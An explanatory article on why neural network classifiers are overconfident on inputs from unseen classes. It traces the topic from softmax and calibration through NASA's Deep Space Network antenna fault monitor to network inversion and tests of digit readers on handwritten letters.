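# Why neural network classifiers are confident about inputs they were never trained on

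## What a classifier's confidence measures

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. If the only classes are cat and dog, a trained network given a photograph of a penguin still returns "cat" or "dog", because it has no other outputs, and it often does so with a probability close to 100%. Researchers reported this behaviour from 1989 onwards in networks that read digits or monitored machinery for faults, and again in the much larger networks of the 2010s. In 2019, researchers proved that a broad family of networks must behave this way on some inputs.

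The penguin comes from an unseen class, meaning one with no examples in the training data and no output in the network. The broader term "out-of-distribution input" covers any input from a different source than the training data. This includes the penguin and also an image of random noise, which belongs to no class.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with a function that Bridle (1990), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, called softmax. Bridle worked on speech recognition and wanted outputs that behave like a probability distribution, so that every output is positive and they all add up to one. Exponentiating the logits secures the first property and dividing by the total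 secures the second:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, n is the number of classes and pₖ is the resulting probability. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

Suppose the penguin photograph produces a logit of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Since exp(6) is about 403.4 and exp(1) about 2.7, softmax gives "cat" 403.4 out of 406.1, or 99.3%. It gives the same 99.3% if the logits are −94 and −99, even though such low scores might suggest that the picture resembles neither animal. Subtracting 100 from every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(−100), which cancels in the division. With two classes, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the logits, and the gap is 5 in both cases. The confidence therefore omits anything the overall level of the logits might have revealed about the picture,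 which is why some later detection methods use the size of the logits instead.

Because the outputs must add up to one, there is no "none of the above", as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) puts it. If the only classes are "dog" and "cat", a low probability for "dog" means a high one for "cat".

Training sets the logits by reducing a loss, usually cross-entropy, which for each labelled example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.007 when that probability is 99.3%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. Bridle showed that the gradient of this loss with respect to a logit is the output minus its target. For a cat photograph at 99.3%, that difference is −0.007, which is still not zero, so further training keeps widening the gap between the logits.

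On familiar data, a classifier usually gives nearly all of the probability to one class. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of defences against copying a classifier from its outputs, found a median confidence above 99.999% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the median was about 99.4%. Such high confidence is not a fault if the answers are right nearly as often. But it shows that a classifier uses only a small part of the scale for ordinary inputs, so a confidence of 99.3% is not remarkable.

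### What the output estimates

These outputs are reasonably called probabilities because training pushes them towards the true probability of each class given the input, as Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. For example, a certain blurred image might show a cat 80% of the time and a dog 20% of the time across all the data. The target for the "cat" output is 1 when the image shows a cat and 0 when it shows a dog. If the network outputs q for this image, its average squared error is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which is lowest at q = 0.8. The average cross-entropy, −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), is lowest at the same point. In general, the output that minimizes either loss is the average target given the input. Since the target is 1 for a class and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of that class.

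Richard and Lippmann's proofs handle each output separately. For softmax, the result follows from an expression in Bridle's paper, in which the expected loss is the relative entropy between the true class probabilities and the network's, averaged over the inputs, plus a term that the network cannot change. Relative entropy measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. In practice, according to Richard and Lippmann, the probabilities match only if there is enough training data, the network is complex enough to represent the true probabilities, and the class proportions in training reflect those in use.

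The data that define "the true probability" contain only cats and dogs, so the network estimates the probability of "cat" given the photograph and given that it shows a cat or a dog. A photograph of a penguin does not meet the second condition. Bridle's derivation for a word recogniser includes this kind of condition, since it treats a sound sequence that "could only have come from" one of a set of known models. Later work on unseen classes includes the condition in the notation. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) defines softmax as the probability of a class given the input and given that the input belongs to one of the known classes, and *Latent Cognizance* (2021) interprets it the same way.

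To get the probability that most users want, one has to multiply by a factor that the classifier never computes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the product, which for the example is

P(cat | photo) = P(cat | photo, known class) × P(known class | photo)

If the chance that the penguin photograph shows a cat or a dog is 1%, then the probability of "cat" is 0.993 × 0.01, just under 1%. The softmax output of 99.3% could still be an accurate estimate of the first factor, the probability of "cat" given that the photograph shows a cat or a dog. Reading it as the overall probability of "cat" requires assuming that every input shows one of the two animals, which is the closed-set assumption. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) states that training a model only on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other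 classes exist.

Many researchers have warned against the confusion. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects their statements, including one from 2020 by van Amersfoort and colleagues that softmax can reliably capture only aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty in the data themselves. The blurred image that could be either animal is an example. Uncertainty about whether the network has learned anything relevant to the input is a different quantity.

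### Where there are no data

The training loss does not require the first factor to fall to 50% for a penguin, so low confidence can't be relied on as a warning. Bridle's expression weights each input's mismatch by how often that input occurs, so an input that never occurs contributes nothing. With a real training set, the loss is a sum over the examples in it. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every cat and dog photograph in the set therefore have the same loss, even if one gives penguins 50% and the other gives them 99.99%. The form of the network and the course of training determine which of the two results.

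Richard and Lippmann could watch this happen in simulations where they knew the true probabilities. They used a single number as input and classes with bell-shaped distributions, with 4,000 training examples per class. They compared three types of network, all trained on squared error and without softmax. The estimates were best where at least one class was common and worst where the input was improbable under every class. In those thin regions the three networks parted ways:

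- The multilayer perceptron, a feedforward network whose units apply a squashing function to weighted sums, stayed closest to the true class probabilities.
- The radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, dropped quickly to zero on all outputs, whatever the true probabilities were.
- A network built from high-order polynomials behaved erratically.

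The perceptron's outputs also added up to about one everywhere, although nothing in its training forced them to. So leaving out softmax does not by itself give a network a way to reject an input. The perceptron did best by the 1991 paper's standard, and the radial basis function network did badly. The ranking is nearly reversed when the networks are judged on how well they reject inputs unlike their training data.

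Even a perfect estimate of the class probabilities can be extremely confident about an input unlike anything in the data. Suppose a classifier uses only body weight. The cats in its training set average 4 kg and the dogs, all of small breeds, average 8 kg. Both weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and there are as many cats as dogs. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "dog" equal the weight in kilograms minus 6, so the odds are even at 6 kg. A 30 kg emperor penguin gets log-odds of 24, which is a 99.999999996% probability of "dog". Practically no dog in this population weighs that much, since 30 kg is eleven standard deviations above the dogs' average. But it is thirteen above the cats' average, and the classifier's output depends only on how much more likely the weight is for a dog than for a cat. No estimation error is involved. Bridle noted that for two classes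 of this kind, a single unit with a logistic output has exactly the right form to compute the class probability, so a very small network could reproduce the result.

*Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (Spigler, 2017) describes a linear classifier trained on handwritten 0s and 6s that labels a 9 as a 6. The classifier divides all possible images between its two classes, including the vast majority that show nothing recognisable, so it labels every new image as either a 0 or a 6.

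### Other ways of being confidently wrong

Two other failures can also produce confident wrong labels, but in both the correct label is one the classifier could have chosen. A classifier may label an ordinary dog "cat" with 99% confidence, an error on a known class that better training on cats and dogs can help correct. An attacker may also change a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the classifier label it "dog". Bitterwolf and colleagues treat these deliberately altered images, known as adversarial examples, as a separate safety problem from overconfidence on images outside the task.

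The penguin is different because "cat" and "dog" are both wrong, however accurate the classifier is on cats and dogs. This is the failure discussed here, and it can happen without an attacker when a user or sensor supplies something the designers did not list. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified such novel inputs as an important potential source of errors for networks in routine industrial use.

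### Rejection, calibration and AUROC

The obvious safeguard is rejection, where the system declines to classify an input, usually because a score falls below a threshold. Richard and Lippmann give the example of reading the amounts on cheques, where it may cost less to have a person check a doubtful cheque than to record the wrong sum. Suppose a manual check costs 1 and an error costs 10. The expected cost of accepting an answer with confidence p is 10 × (1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is below 0.9, so the system should reject anything under 90%. This rule works for cats and dogs if the probabilities are accurate. The system accepts the penguin at 99.3% because the expected cost appears to be 0.07, but the actual cost is 10 because the answer is certain to be wrong.

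Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier labels 1,000 photographs with about 90% confidence, roughly 900 of the labels should be right, and if only 700 are, the classifier is overconfident at that level. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if a classifier has 95% confidence and 90% accuracy on 800 photographs, and 60% for both on another 200, the error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 percentage points.

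Calibration always refers to a particular set of data. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee it on another, and cites 2019 experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration error grew as the test images became more corrupted. No softmax classifier can be calibrated on unseen classes alone, because its accuracy on them is zero while the largest of its n class probabilities is always at least 1/n. A two-class network that was never trained on penguins, for example, will still classify every penguin with at least 50% confidence.

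A classifier's confidence might still be useful if it tended to be lower for penguins than for cats and dogs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the probability that a detector scores a random known input as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three known photographs have confidences of 99%, 95% and 70%, and two penguins have 97% and 60%. The known photograph scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. Random guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scoring functions have the same AUROC on every possible pair of data sources exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and be badly calibrated,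 or the reverse.

A classifier can also make confident mistakes when its AUROC is high. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, which holds pictures of clothing in the same format. The score was entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, rather than confidence. The AUROC was 97%, yet the network gave some garments very low entropy, as if they were clearly written digits. Many studies therefore also set a threshold that 95% of known inputs pass and report how many out-of-distribution inputs pass it.

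### Discriminative and generative models

All the classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell the listed classes apart. A generative model instead estimates how likely each input is, either overall or within each class, and can then derive the class probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the body-weight example, it would first compute that a 30 kg animal is extremely improbable as either a cat or a dog, and a designer could reject the input before comparing the two. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, considered generative models well suited to detecting novelty and observed that discriminative ones have no built-in way to do it. Generative models also have more to learn, and Smyth warned that they typically scale poorly as the number of input features grows, given a fixed amount of training data. Photographs have many thousands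 of features, and a model's estimate of how likely a photograph is has proved a rather weak detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ranking images by their exact probability density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training images from uniform noise, which need not learn much about what separates a cat from a penguin. For a monitor on the antennas that NASA uses to track spacecraft, Smyth kept a discriminative network for the known classes and added a generative model with an extra "unknown" state.

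## NASA's antenna monitor and the fault it had never seen

Smyth's monitor was for the Deep Space Network, NASA's ground stations in California, Spain and Australia for communicating with distant spacecraft. Each Voyager probe transmits with only 20 watts, so an antenna that points slightly off target can lose data permanently. The largest dishes are 70 metres across and weigh over 8,000 tons with their supports, and each site has only one. A failing part in the motors, gears or hydraulics that steer a dish shows up only indirectly, as a change in sensor readings. Operators often shut an antenna down when its pointing went wrong. Engineers then had to look for the fault, and the conditions that caused it could be hard to reproduce.

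In *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems* (1991), Smyth and Mellstrom described a neural network that would recognise faults while the antenna was running. Both worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates NASA's antenna stations. In an earlier study on simulated data, they had trained a network that was right more than 95% of the time and raised no false alarms.

### Five errors in 596 windows

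The researchers collected real data by switching faulty components in and out of the control loop of a new antenna at Goldstone, in the Mojave Desert. They recorded normal operation and three kinds of fault, cut the recordings into windows of four seconds, or 200 samples, and summarised each window in 12 numbers, called features. Some features were simple statistics, such as the range or variance of a sensor's readings. Others came from an autoregressive model, which predicts each motor-current reading largely from the ones before it. The model's coefficients change when the motor behaves differently.

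The classifier was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 12 sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Smyth and Mellstrom trained the network on 450 windows from early 1991 and tested it at the antenna that November on another 596. It misclassified five of the test windows (0.84%), each time reporting a fault when the antenna was working normally.

They eliminated these errors with a hidden Markov model, which combines the evidence from each window with the estimate from the window before. In an invented example with one possible fault, the antenna is certainly normal at the start and has a 99.9% chance of staying in its current state from one window to the next. A single window whose features are 20 times as likely under the fault as under normal conditions raises the probability of the fault to only 2%. Two more such windows raise it to 89%. The model therefore filters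 out brief false alarms but still detects a real fault within seconds.

This doesn't help when the network mistakes a fault for normal operation in every window, because each new window adds to the evidence for the wrong state.

### Training without one of the faults

Smyth and Mellstrom thought the antenna would quite likely develop a fault missing from the monitor's training data, since there was little hope of assembling a complete library of faults. Smyth later wrote that a large antenna has thousands of possible faults, and that each is very unlikely but there is a significant chance that at least one will occur over time.

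To find out what the network would do, Smyth and Mellstrom trained it on only three of the four classes and then gave it data from the fourth, which was one of the faults. They trained a second model on the same three classes for comparison. This was a generative model based on kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve, the kernel, on every training point and averages the curves. For a single feature x and training values x₁ to x_N, the estimated density is

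f(x) = (1 / Nh) × [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − x_N)/h)]

where K is the kernel and h sets its width. The estimate is high where training points are crowded together and falls towards zero away from them. Because the full method has to store every training point and compare each new input with all of them, Smyth and Mellstrom used an approximation with five broader curves per class. The two models were about equally good at telling the three trained classes apart.

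For each model, Smyth and Mellstrom plotted how well the new data fitted the "normal" class and compared this with the typical fit of normal training data. Both models matched the new fault to "normal" more closely than to either known fault. But the kernel model gave the new data a much lower likelihood than its training data, so a threshold on likelihood could have caught the fault. The network's score for "normal" was higher on the new fault than on the normal windows it had trained on. They concluded that in use the presence of a new fault "would be completely masked".

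The score here was a log-likelihood and not the softmax confidence of later studies. A network output estimates the probability of a class given the features, and dividing it by the overall frequency of the class gives a kind of likelihood. By Bayes' rule,

P(normal | x) / P(normal) = p(x | normal) / p(x)

The kernel model estimates p(x | normal) directly. The network supplies only the ratio p(x | normal) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of the features across all the trained classes. For a new fault, both densities may be tiny and their ratio can still be large, so the network's score doesn't show the low density that would have exposed the fault.

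The experiment covers one omitted fault on one antenna, and it doesn't give a detection rate. But it shows that a network can be highly accurate on the known states and still fail completely on a new one.

### How a new fault can look more normal than normal

The body-weight classifier behaves the same way. It gives a dog of average weight, 8 kg, an 88% probability of being a dog, but the 30 kg penguin almost 100%, because the penguin is on the same side of the 6 kg boundary and much further from it. A new fault can likewise push a feature further from the boundary than it is in any normal window.

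Smyth and Mellstrom gave two reasons for the network's behaviour. One is the shape of the sigmoid unit, which responds to inputs over an unlimited range. As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, the weighted sum into a typical unit keeps growing or keeps falling, so the unit settles near 1 or near 0 and stays there. The outputs settle too, and nothing forces them to settle at low values. According to Smyth and Mellstrom, ordinary training tends to leave at least one class with a large output far from the data. (In the networks covered by the 2019 proof, whose units have no upper limit, confidence can go on growing.)

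The other reason is that a discriminative model learns only the differences between classes. A model that finds the boundary at 6 kg, for example, has not learned how heavy a dog can be. Smyth and Mellstrom added that the response to a distant input can be somewhat arbitrary, because the initial conditions of training or the particular training examples may affect which side of a boundary the input falls on.

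The chemical engineers Kramer and Leonard had already discussed this poor extrapolation in a 1990 article on diagnosing faults in chemical plants, which Smyth and Mellstrom cite. Leonard and Kramer (1991) made the criticism explicit in *Radial basis function networks for classifying process faults*, writing that standard training of a sigmoid network has no mechanism for identifying regions that belong to none of the known classes.

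In *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, a lecture at a conference on safety-critical systems, Kramer (1992) illustrated the problem with three classes, two measurements and 30 training examples per class. A sigmoid network divided the plane between the classes with straight boundaries, often close to the edge of a class. Kramer suggested checking whether the outputs added up to one, since a sum far from one indicates that the network had too little training data in that region. But a sum near one is little evidence that there was enough data, because the perceptron in Richard and Lippmann's simulations would have passed the check everywhere. The check is useless with softmax, whose outputs always add up to one.

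Kramer preferred radial basis function networks, but in the example even these passed the check almost everywhere, so the check flagged no region as new. Kramer therefore looked at the hidden units instead of the outputs. Each unit's activation is 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 with distance, so the system could treat an input as new if no unit's activation reached a cutoff such as 0.5. The method worked even better with elliptical units, which can follow the shape of the data around them.

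The same units could also provide a density estimate. Kramer calculated a local density for each unit from the number of training points near it and the volume it covered, then combined these values according to the units' activations. Far from all the centres, the activations approach zero, so the estimate does too. A monitor built on this estimate could detect faults after training on normal operation alone, for example by raising an alarm for anything outside the region that holds 95% of normal data.

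### A monitor with an "unknown" state

A density model can show that an input is improbable under every known class, but the designer still has to decide how improbable an input must be before rejecting it. Smyth and Mellstrom warned that training data almost always fit such a model better than new data from the same class do. A threshold taken directly from the training data would therefore reject too many ordinary windows.

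Smyth and Mellstrom (1993), in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, replaced the threshold with an extra state called "unknown", which had its own probability density. They had no data to estimate this density from, so they assumed that every feature value within certain limits was equally likely. Two of the three features were autoregressive coefficients of the motor current, which must lie in a known triangle if the signal is statistically stable over time. The third was the standard deviation of the sensor voltage that measures the current. It was about 20 millivolts in normal operation, and experience suggested that it should not exceed 1 volt under any fault.

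The monitor in this study used two bell-shaped densities instead of a neural network. Smyth and Mellstrom fitted one to normal data and the other to an amplifier fault, using one day's recordings, and tested the monitor on another day's. They then swapped the days and repeated the test. The test data also contained a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and an intermittent encoder failure, none of which the monitor had trained on. The encoder failure had not been staged. The monitor identified all three as unknown, though not perfectly. It also reported some brief disturbances during a supposedly normal period. After rechecking the sensor data, Smyth and Mellstrom judged that these were probably real events that nobody had noticed.

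Density models tend to be less accurate than discriminative ones at telling the known faults apart. The 1993 report therefore suggested combining the two, and Smyth tested the combination later that year, crediting the original idea to Lippmann. The hybrid uses the same product that turns "cat, given a cat or a dog" into the overall probability of "cat":

P(normal | x) = P(normal | x, known) × P(known | x)

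The network supplies the first factor. The second is one minus the probability of the unknown state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(unknown | x) = π p(x | unknown) / [π p(x | unknown) + (1 − π) p(x | known)]

Here π is the probability of an unknown state before seeing the data, and p(x | known) is a density fitted to all the training data, regardless of class.

Suppose the network gives "normal" a probability of 0.99 for some window. The designer has set π to 0.25, and the densities at this point are 0.01 for the unknown state and 0.0001 for the known states. The two terms in the denominator are 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and 0.75 × 0.0001 = 0.000075. The probability of "unknown" is therefore 0.0025 / 0.002575, or about 97%. The known states share the remaining 3%, and "normal" gets 99% of that share, so its final probability is also about 3%.

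In a more ordinary window, the density of the known data might be 0.5. The probability of "unknown" then drops to 0.7%, and "normal" gets 98%. The network's output is 0.99 in both windows, so the probabilities differ only because the density does.

### The live run

Smyth tested the hybrid on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, with software running in real time on a Macintosh II. The network had eight hidden units and distinguished normal operation from three faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short circuit in an amplifier. The density model used only the two features, out of 12, that seemed most sensitive to changes in the system. A hidden Markov model again linked the windows.

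The designer also had to specify how often each state would occur and how long it would last. Smyth assumed that known faults lasted an hour on average. He assumed that unknown ones occurred every 20 minutes and lasted ten seconds, because many were thought to be short disturbances. In a Markov model, a state lasts an average of 1 / (1 − p) windows, where p is the chance that it continues for another window. Ten seconds is two and a half windows, so p is 0.6 for the unknown state. For a known fault, it is about 0.999.

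The run lasted about an hour, and Smyth introduced one known fault after 15 minutes and another after 45. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, when the antenna was supposed to be working normally, the hybrid classified its state as unknown. The original sensor data, inspected after this apparent false alarm, showed large disturbances of unknown origin at that time. Without the density model, the network also detected a problem but labelled it as one of the known faults, so an engineer acting on that label would have looked for a failure that had not happened.

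This event was unplanned, which makes it better evidence than a fault deliberately left out of training, but it was only one event. Smyth also repeated the earlier kind of test by leaving various known faults out of training, and reported that the hybrid classified them as unknown in every case, but didn't say how many cases he tested. A density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the hybrid, but it was significantly worse at distinguishing known ones, so the network's contribution was to improve the diagnosis of known states.

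The laboratory planned to install the system at all its new antennas, starting at Goldstone in late 1994. It would warn operators and save unusual data so that engineers could look for the cause later.

### Assuming a density for faults that nobody has seen

Smyth said the method's primary weakness was that it needs a density for the unknown state, and described choosing one as "basically ill-posed". The choice can change the monitor's answer, as the invented window shows. A flat density must add up to one over the whole permitted range, so a wider range makes it lower everywhere. If the designer made the permitted range of each of two features ten times as wide, the density of the unknown state would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. For the same data, the probability of "unknown" would then fall from 97% to 25%, and the monitor would give "normal" a probability of 74%.

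A flat density for the unknown class also amounts to a threshold on the density of the known data. With the original numbers, "unknown" is the more probable answer whenever that density is below 0.0025 / 0.75, or about 0.0033. Smyth acknowledged this and saw the assumed density as a way to set the threshold automatically. According to the 1993 report, the choice could never be purely objective, and a designer can trade missed faults against false alarms by moving the limits. The justification given was that physical knowledge, such as the 1-volt limit, is better than none. That is reasonable for a motor whose behaviour engineers understand, but equivalent limits are harder to specify for a photograph.

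Bishop applied density estimation to a different industrial network, which monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. Smyth wanted the antenna monitor to give an extra answer, whereas *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* uses the density of the training inputs to judge how far to trust the answers the network already gives. Inputs in low-density regions count as novel, and Bishop examined how this novelty was related to the reliability of the network's outputs. He wanted to address an obstacle to industrial use, the difficulty of showing that a network will remain reliable in routine service.

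### From two features to thousands

Smyth warned that density models scale poorly as features are added. Dividing each feature's range into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two features and a trillion for 12, but the first antenna network had only 450 training windows. A density model also has to describe features unrelated to the antenna's state, which a discriminative network can learn to ignore, and Smyth and Mellstrom warned that these features can make the density model a poor one. Smyth therefore used only two features for the density. A new fault that affected only the other ten would leave the density unchanged, so the monitor would not detect that it was new.

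Deep generative models, which appeared much later, seemed to remove this limitation because they can fit densities to whole images. But Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that such models can assign higher likelihoods to images from a different source than to the kind they were trained on. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, so a threshold that rejects improbable inputs would let the house numbers through. The kernel model for the antenna did the opposite, giving the new fault a much lower likelihood than the training data.

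An input can have a high density without resembling the training data, even if the density is exactly right. A small colour photograph in the CIFAR-10 format consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose, unrealistically, that each number varied independently around mid-grey according to a normal distribution. The most probable image would then be plain grey, with a density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical image. Yet practically every image drawn from this distribution would be speckled, because 3,072 independent numbers almost never all fall close to their average. A detector that rejected only low densities would therefore accept a plain grey image, even though it would be unlike anything in the training data.

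## Letters and random patterns shown to digit readers

A test on a new fault or a new kind of picture covers only inputs that the researchers thought of. Linden and Kindermann (1989) searched for other inputs that a trained network would wrongly accept. In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, they chose an output first, such as a confident "8", and then adjusted the input until the network produced it.

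Williams (1986) had introduced this technique, known as inversion, for a different purpose in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*. The network was a small version of NETtalk, which converts English spelling into speech sounds, and running it backwards produced attempts to spell words from their sounds. Linden (1992) says in the Usenet post *Re: Network Inversion* that he and Kindermann came up with the idea independently and tried it on handwritten digits in 1988 and 1989.

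### Running a network backwards

Training and inversion both use gradient descent, which lowers an error through many small steps. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. In inversion, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, gives the procedure in detail. To find an image that the network accepts as an "8":

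1. Set the target outputs to 1 for "8" and 0 for the other nine digits.
2. Fill the image with random on and off pixels.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the error E, based on the squared differences between the outputs and their targets.
4. Work back through the layers to find how E would change if each pixel changed slightly.
5. Change every pixel a little in the direction that lowers E, then return to step 3. Stop when E falls below a chosen limit.

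For a pixel xᵢ and a step size η, the basic form of the fifth step is

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η ∂E/∂xᵢ

Repeated steps of this kind could push a pixel far outside the range of a real image. Vasconcelos therefore wrote each pixel as a sigmoid function of another variable, u, and adjusted u instead. The sigmoid keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. Raising u from about 2.2 to 5, for example, raises the pixel only from 0.9 to 0.993.

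Linden and Kindermann noted that different starting images lead to different results, since many images can produce the same output. The procedure in *The Algorithm* (1995), a page from a neural network simulator's manual, starts with a uniform pattern instead of a random one.

E doesn't measure whether the image looks like a digit. Vasconcelos trained networks on digits from postcodes on British envelopes, first machine-printed and then handwritten, and inverted them for each class from 0 to 9. The images the networks accepted were badly deformed and looked largely random. Because a pixel with the value 0 doesn't contribute to weight changes during training, he also tried coding the "off" pixels as −1, but the accepted images looked no more like digits.

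Inversion works on newer networks too. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, trained a second network to generate images that a classifier would label with high confidence. The classifiers were convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) with softmax outputs, trained on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave near-certain labels to generated images that were distinctly different from their training data. *TIE* (2025) makes inversion part of training so that a classifier can learn to exclude unfamiliar inputs.

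Inversion searches for failures, so it can show that meaningless images with confident labels exist, but it can't show how often a digit reader would accept something that turned up by chance. Smieja and Mühlenbein had posed that problem with an imaginary dog that puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended digit reader. Measuring how often such inputs are accepted requires images that nobody has optimised to fool the network.

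### Three classifiers with similar error rates

Lee (1991), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of classifier on a large database of handwritten digits. The first was a multilayer network trained by backpropagation, the usual way of computing the gradient for each weight. Its hidden units had local receptive fields, so each took input from only a small patch of the image. The second was a radial basis function network. The third was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stored the training images and labelled a new image according to the most similar stored ones.

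In Lee's comparison, the backpropagation, radial and nearest-neighbour classifiers had similarly low error rates, although some researchers had thought that only carefully designed multilayer networks might achieve them. The backpropagation network was the best overall in memory use and classification speed, but the slowest to train. It could also return "false positive" classifications when the input wasn't a digit. The radial network gave a more effective confidence measure for rejecting ambiguous inputs. According to Vasconcelos, Lee also found that the radial and nearest-neighbour classifiers could readily reject random shapes that the backpropagation network accepted with high confidence.

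Someone choosing between the three by their error rates on digits would therefore have had no warning of this difference.

### Testing a digit reader on 7,800 letters

Vasconcelos measured the problem by showing handwritten letters to a network trained only on digits. British postcodes contain both letters and digits, so a machine that reads them could easily pass a letter to a digit classifier.

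Each character was a black-and-white image of 16 by 24 pixels, which gave the network 384 inputs. The multilayer perceptron had one hidden layer of 80 units and ten outputs, one per digit. Vasconcelos trained it on 1,000 digits, tested it on 2,000 others, then showed it 7,800 letters, 300 for each letter of the alphabet. He compared it with a radial basis function network that had 1,000 hidden units.

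The thesis uses "confidence level" to mean a margin between outputs. The network accepts an image only if its largest output exceeds every other output by at least this margin. At a margin of 0.45, an image passes if the output for "8" is 0.9 and the next highest is 0.3, but fails if the next highest is 0.7. An image whose largest output is only 0.5 also passes if all the others are close to zero, so the margin differs from confidence in the sense of the largest class probability.

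| Network | Margin | Digits correct | Digits wrong | Digits rejected | Letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 80 units | 0 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard, 80 units | 0.25 | 88.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Standard, 80 units | 0.45 | 80.8% | 2.6% | 16.6% | 46% |
| Standard, 80 units | 0.65 | 72.9% | 1.7% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Radial, 1,000 units | 0 | 91.1% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Radial, 1,000 units | 0.15 | 85.7% | 3.4% | 10.9% | 44% |
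| Radial, 1,000 units | 0.25 | 80.3% | 1.4% | 18.3% | 63% |
| Radial, 1,000 units | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.4% | 32.9% | 82% |

At a margin of 0.45, the standard network rejected 46% of the letters and classified the rest, more than 4,200, as digits. This margin also lowered its correct digit recognition from 92.0% to 80.8%. The radial network recognised a similar share of digits, 80.3%, at a margin of 0.25, and rejected 63% of the letters.

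Comparing the two networks at the same margin would exaggerate the difference, because at 0.45 the radial network rejected 82% of the letters but also about a third of the digits. The networks can also be compared at margins where they misread similar shares of the digits. The radial network at 0.25 misread 1.4% and the standard one at 0.65 misread 1.7%. At these margins they rejected almost the same share of the letters, but the radial network read 80.3% of the digits correctly, against 72.9% for the standard one. Depending on the margin, the radial network can therefore reject more letters or read more digits correctly than the standard one.

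Small differences between these figures mean little. At a margin of 0.55, the standard network recognised 81.3% of the digits, slightly more than at 0.45. Raising the margin on a single trained network can only turn accepted images into rejected ones, so at least some of the results must come from separate training runs.

### Letters that look like digits

Vasconcelos left every letter in the test, including those that can look identical to a digit. A handwritten O and 0 may differ only in context, so no classifier that sees one character at a time could reject every letter and keep every digit. He therefore described the test as strict.

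Vasconcelos counted the most common confusions in one run of the standard network at a margin of 0.25. Out of 300 examples of each letter, the network read 288 O's as "0", 261 Z's as "2", 202 I's as "1" and 168 S's as "5". It also read 208 X's as "1", which is harder to explain by resemblance.

These letters explain only part of the result. At that margin the standard network rejected 25% of the 7,800 letter images, so it accepted about 5,850. The five letters above account for 1,500 images. Even if the network accepted all of them, it must also have accepted about 4,350 of the other 6,300, or 69%. Some of the other letters, such as B, also resemble digits, but most of the alphabet doesn't.

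### Boundaries between the classes but not around them

Vasconcelos trained a perceptron on two classes of points in a plane to see where it would accept inputs. He then tested it on a grid that extended well beyond the training points. With a margin of 0.65, the network rejected only the points between the two classes. It confidently classified nearly everything else, including points at the far edges of the grid. A perceptron trained on nine classes gave similar results.

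The points where a hidden unit's weighted sum is zero form a straight line when there are two inputs, or a hyperplane when there are more. The unit's output is above one half on one side and below one half on the other, so a single unit divides the input space in two. Several units can surround a class with hyperplanes, but the network only has to separate the known classes from each other, so training places the hyperplanes between them.

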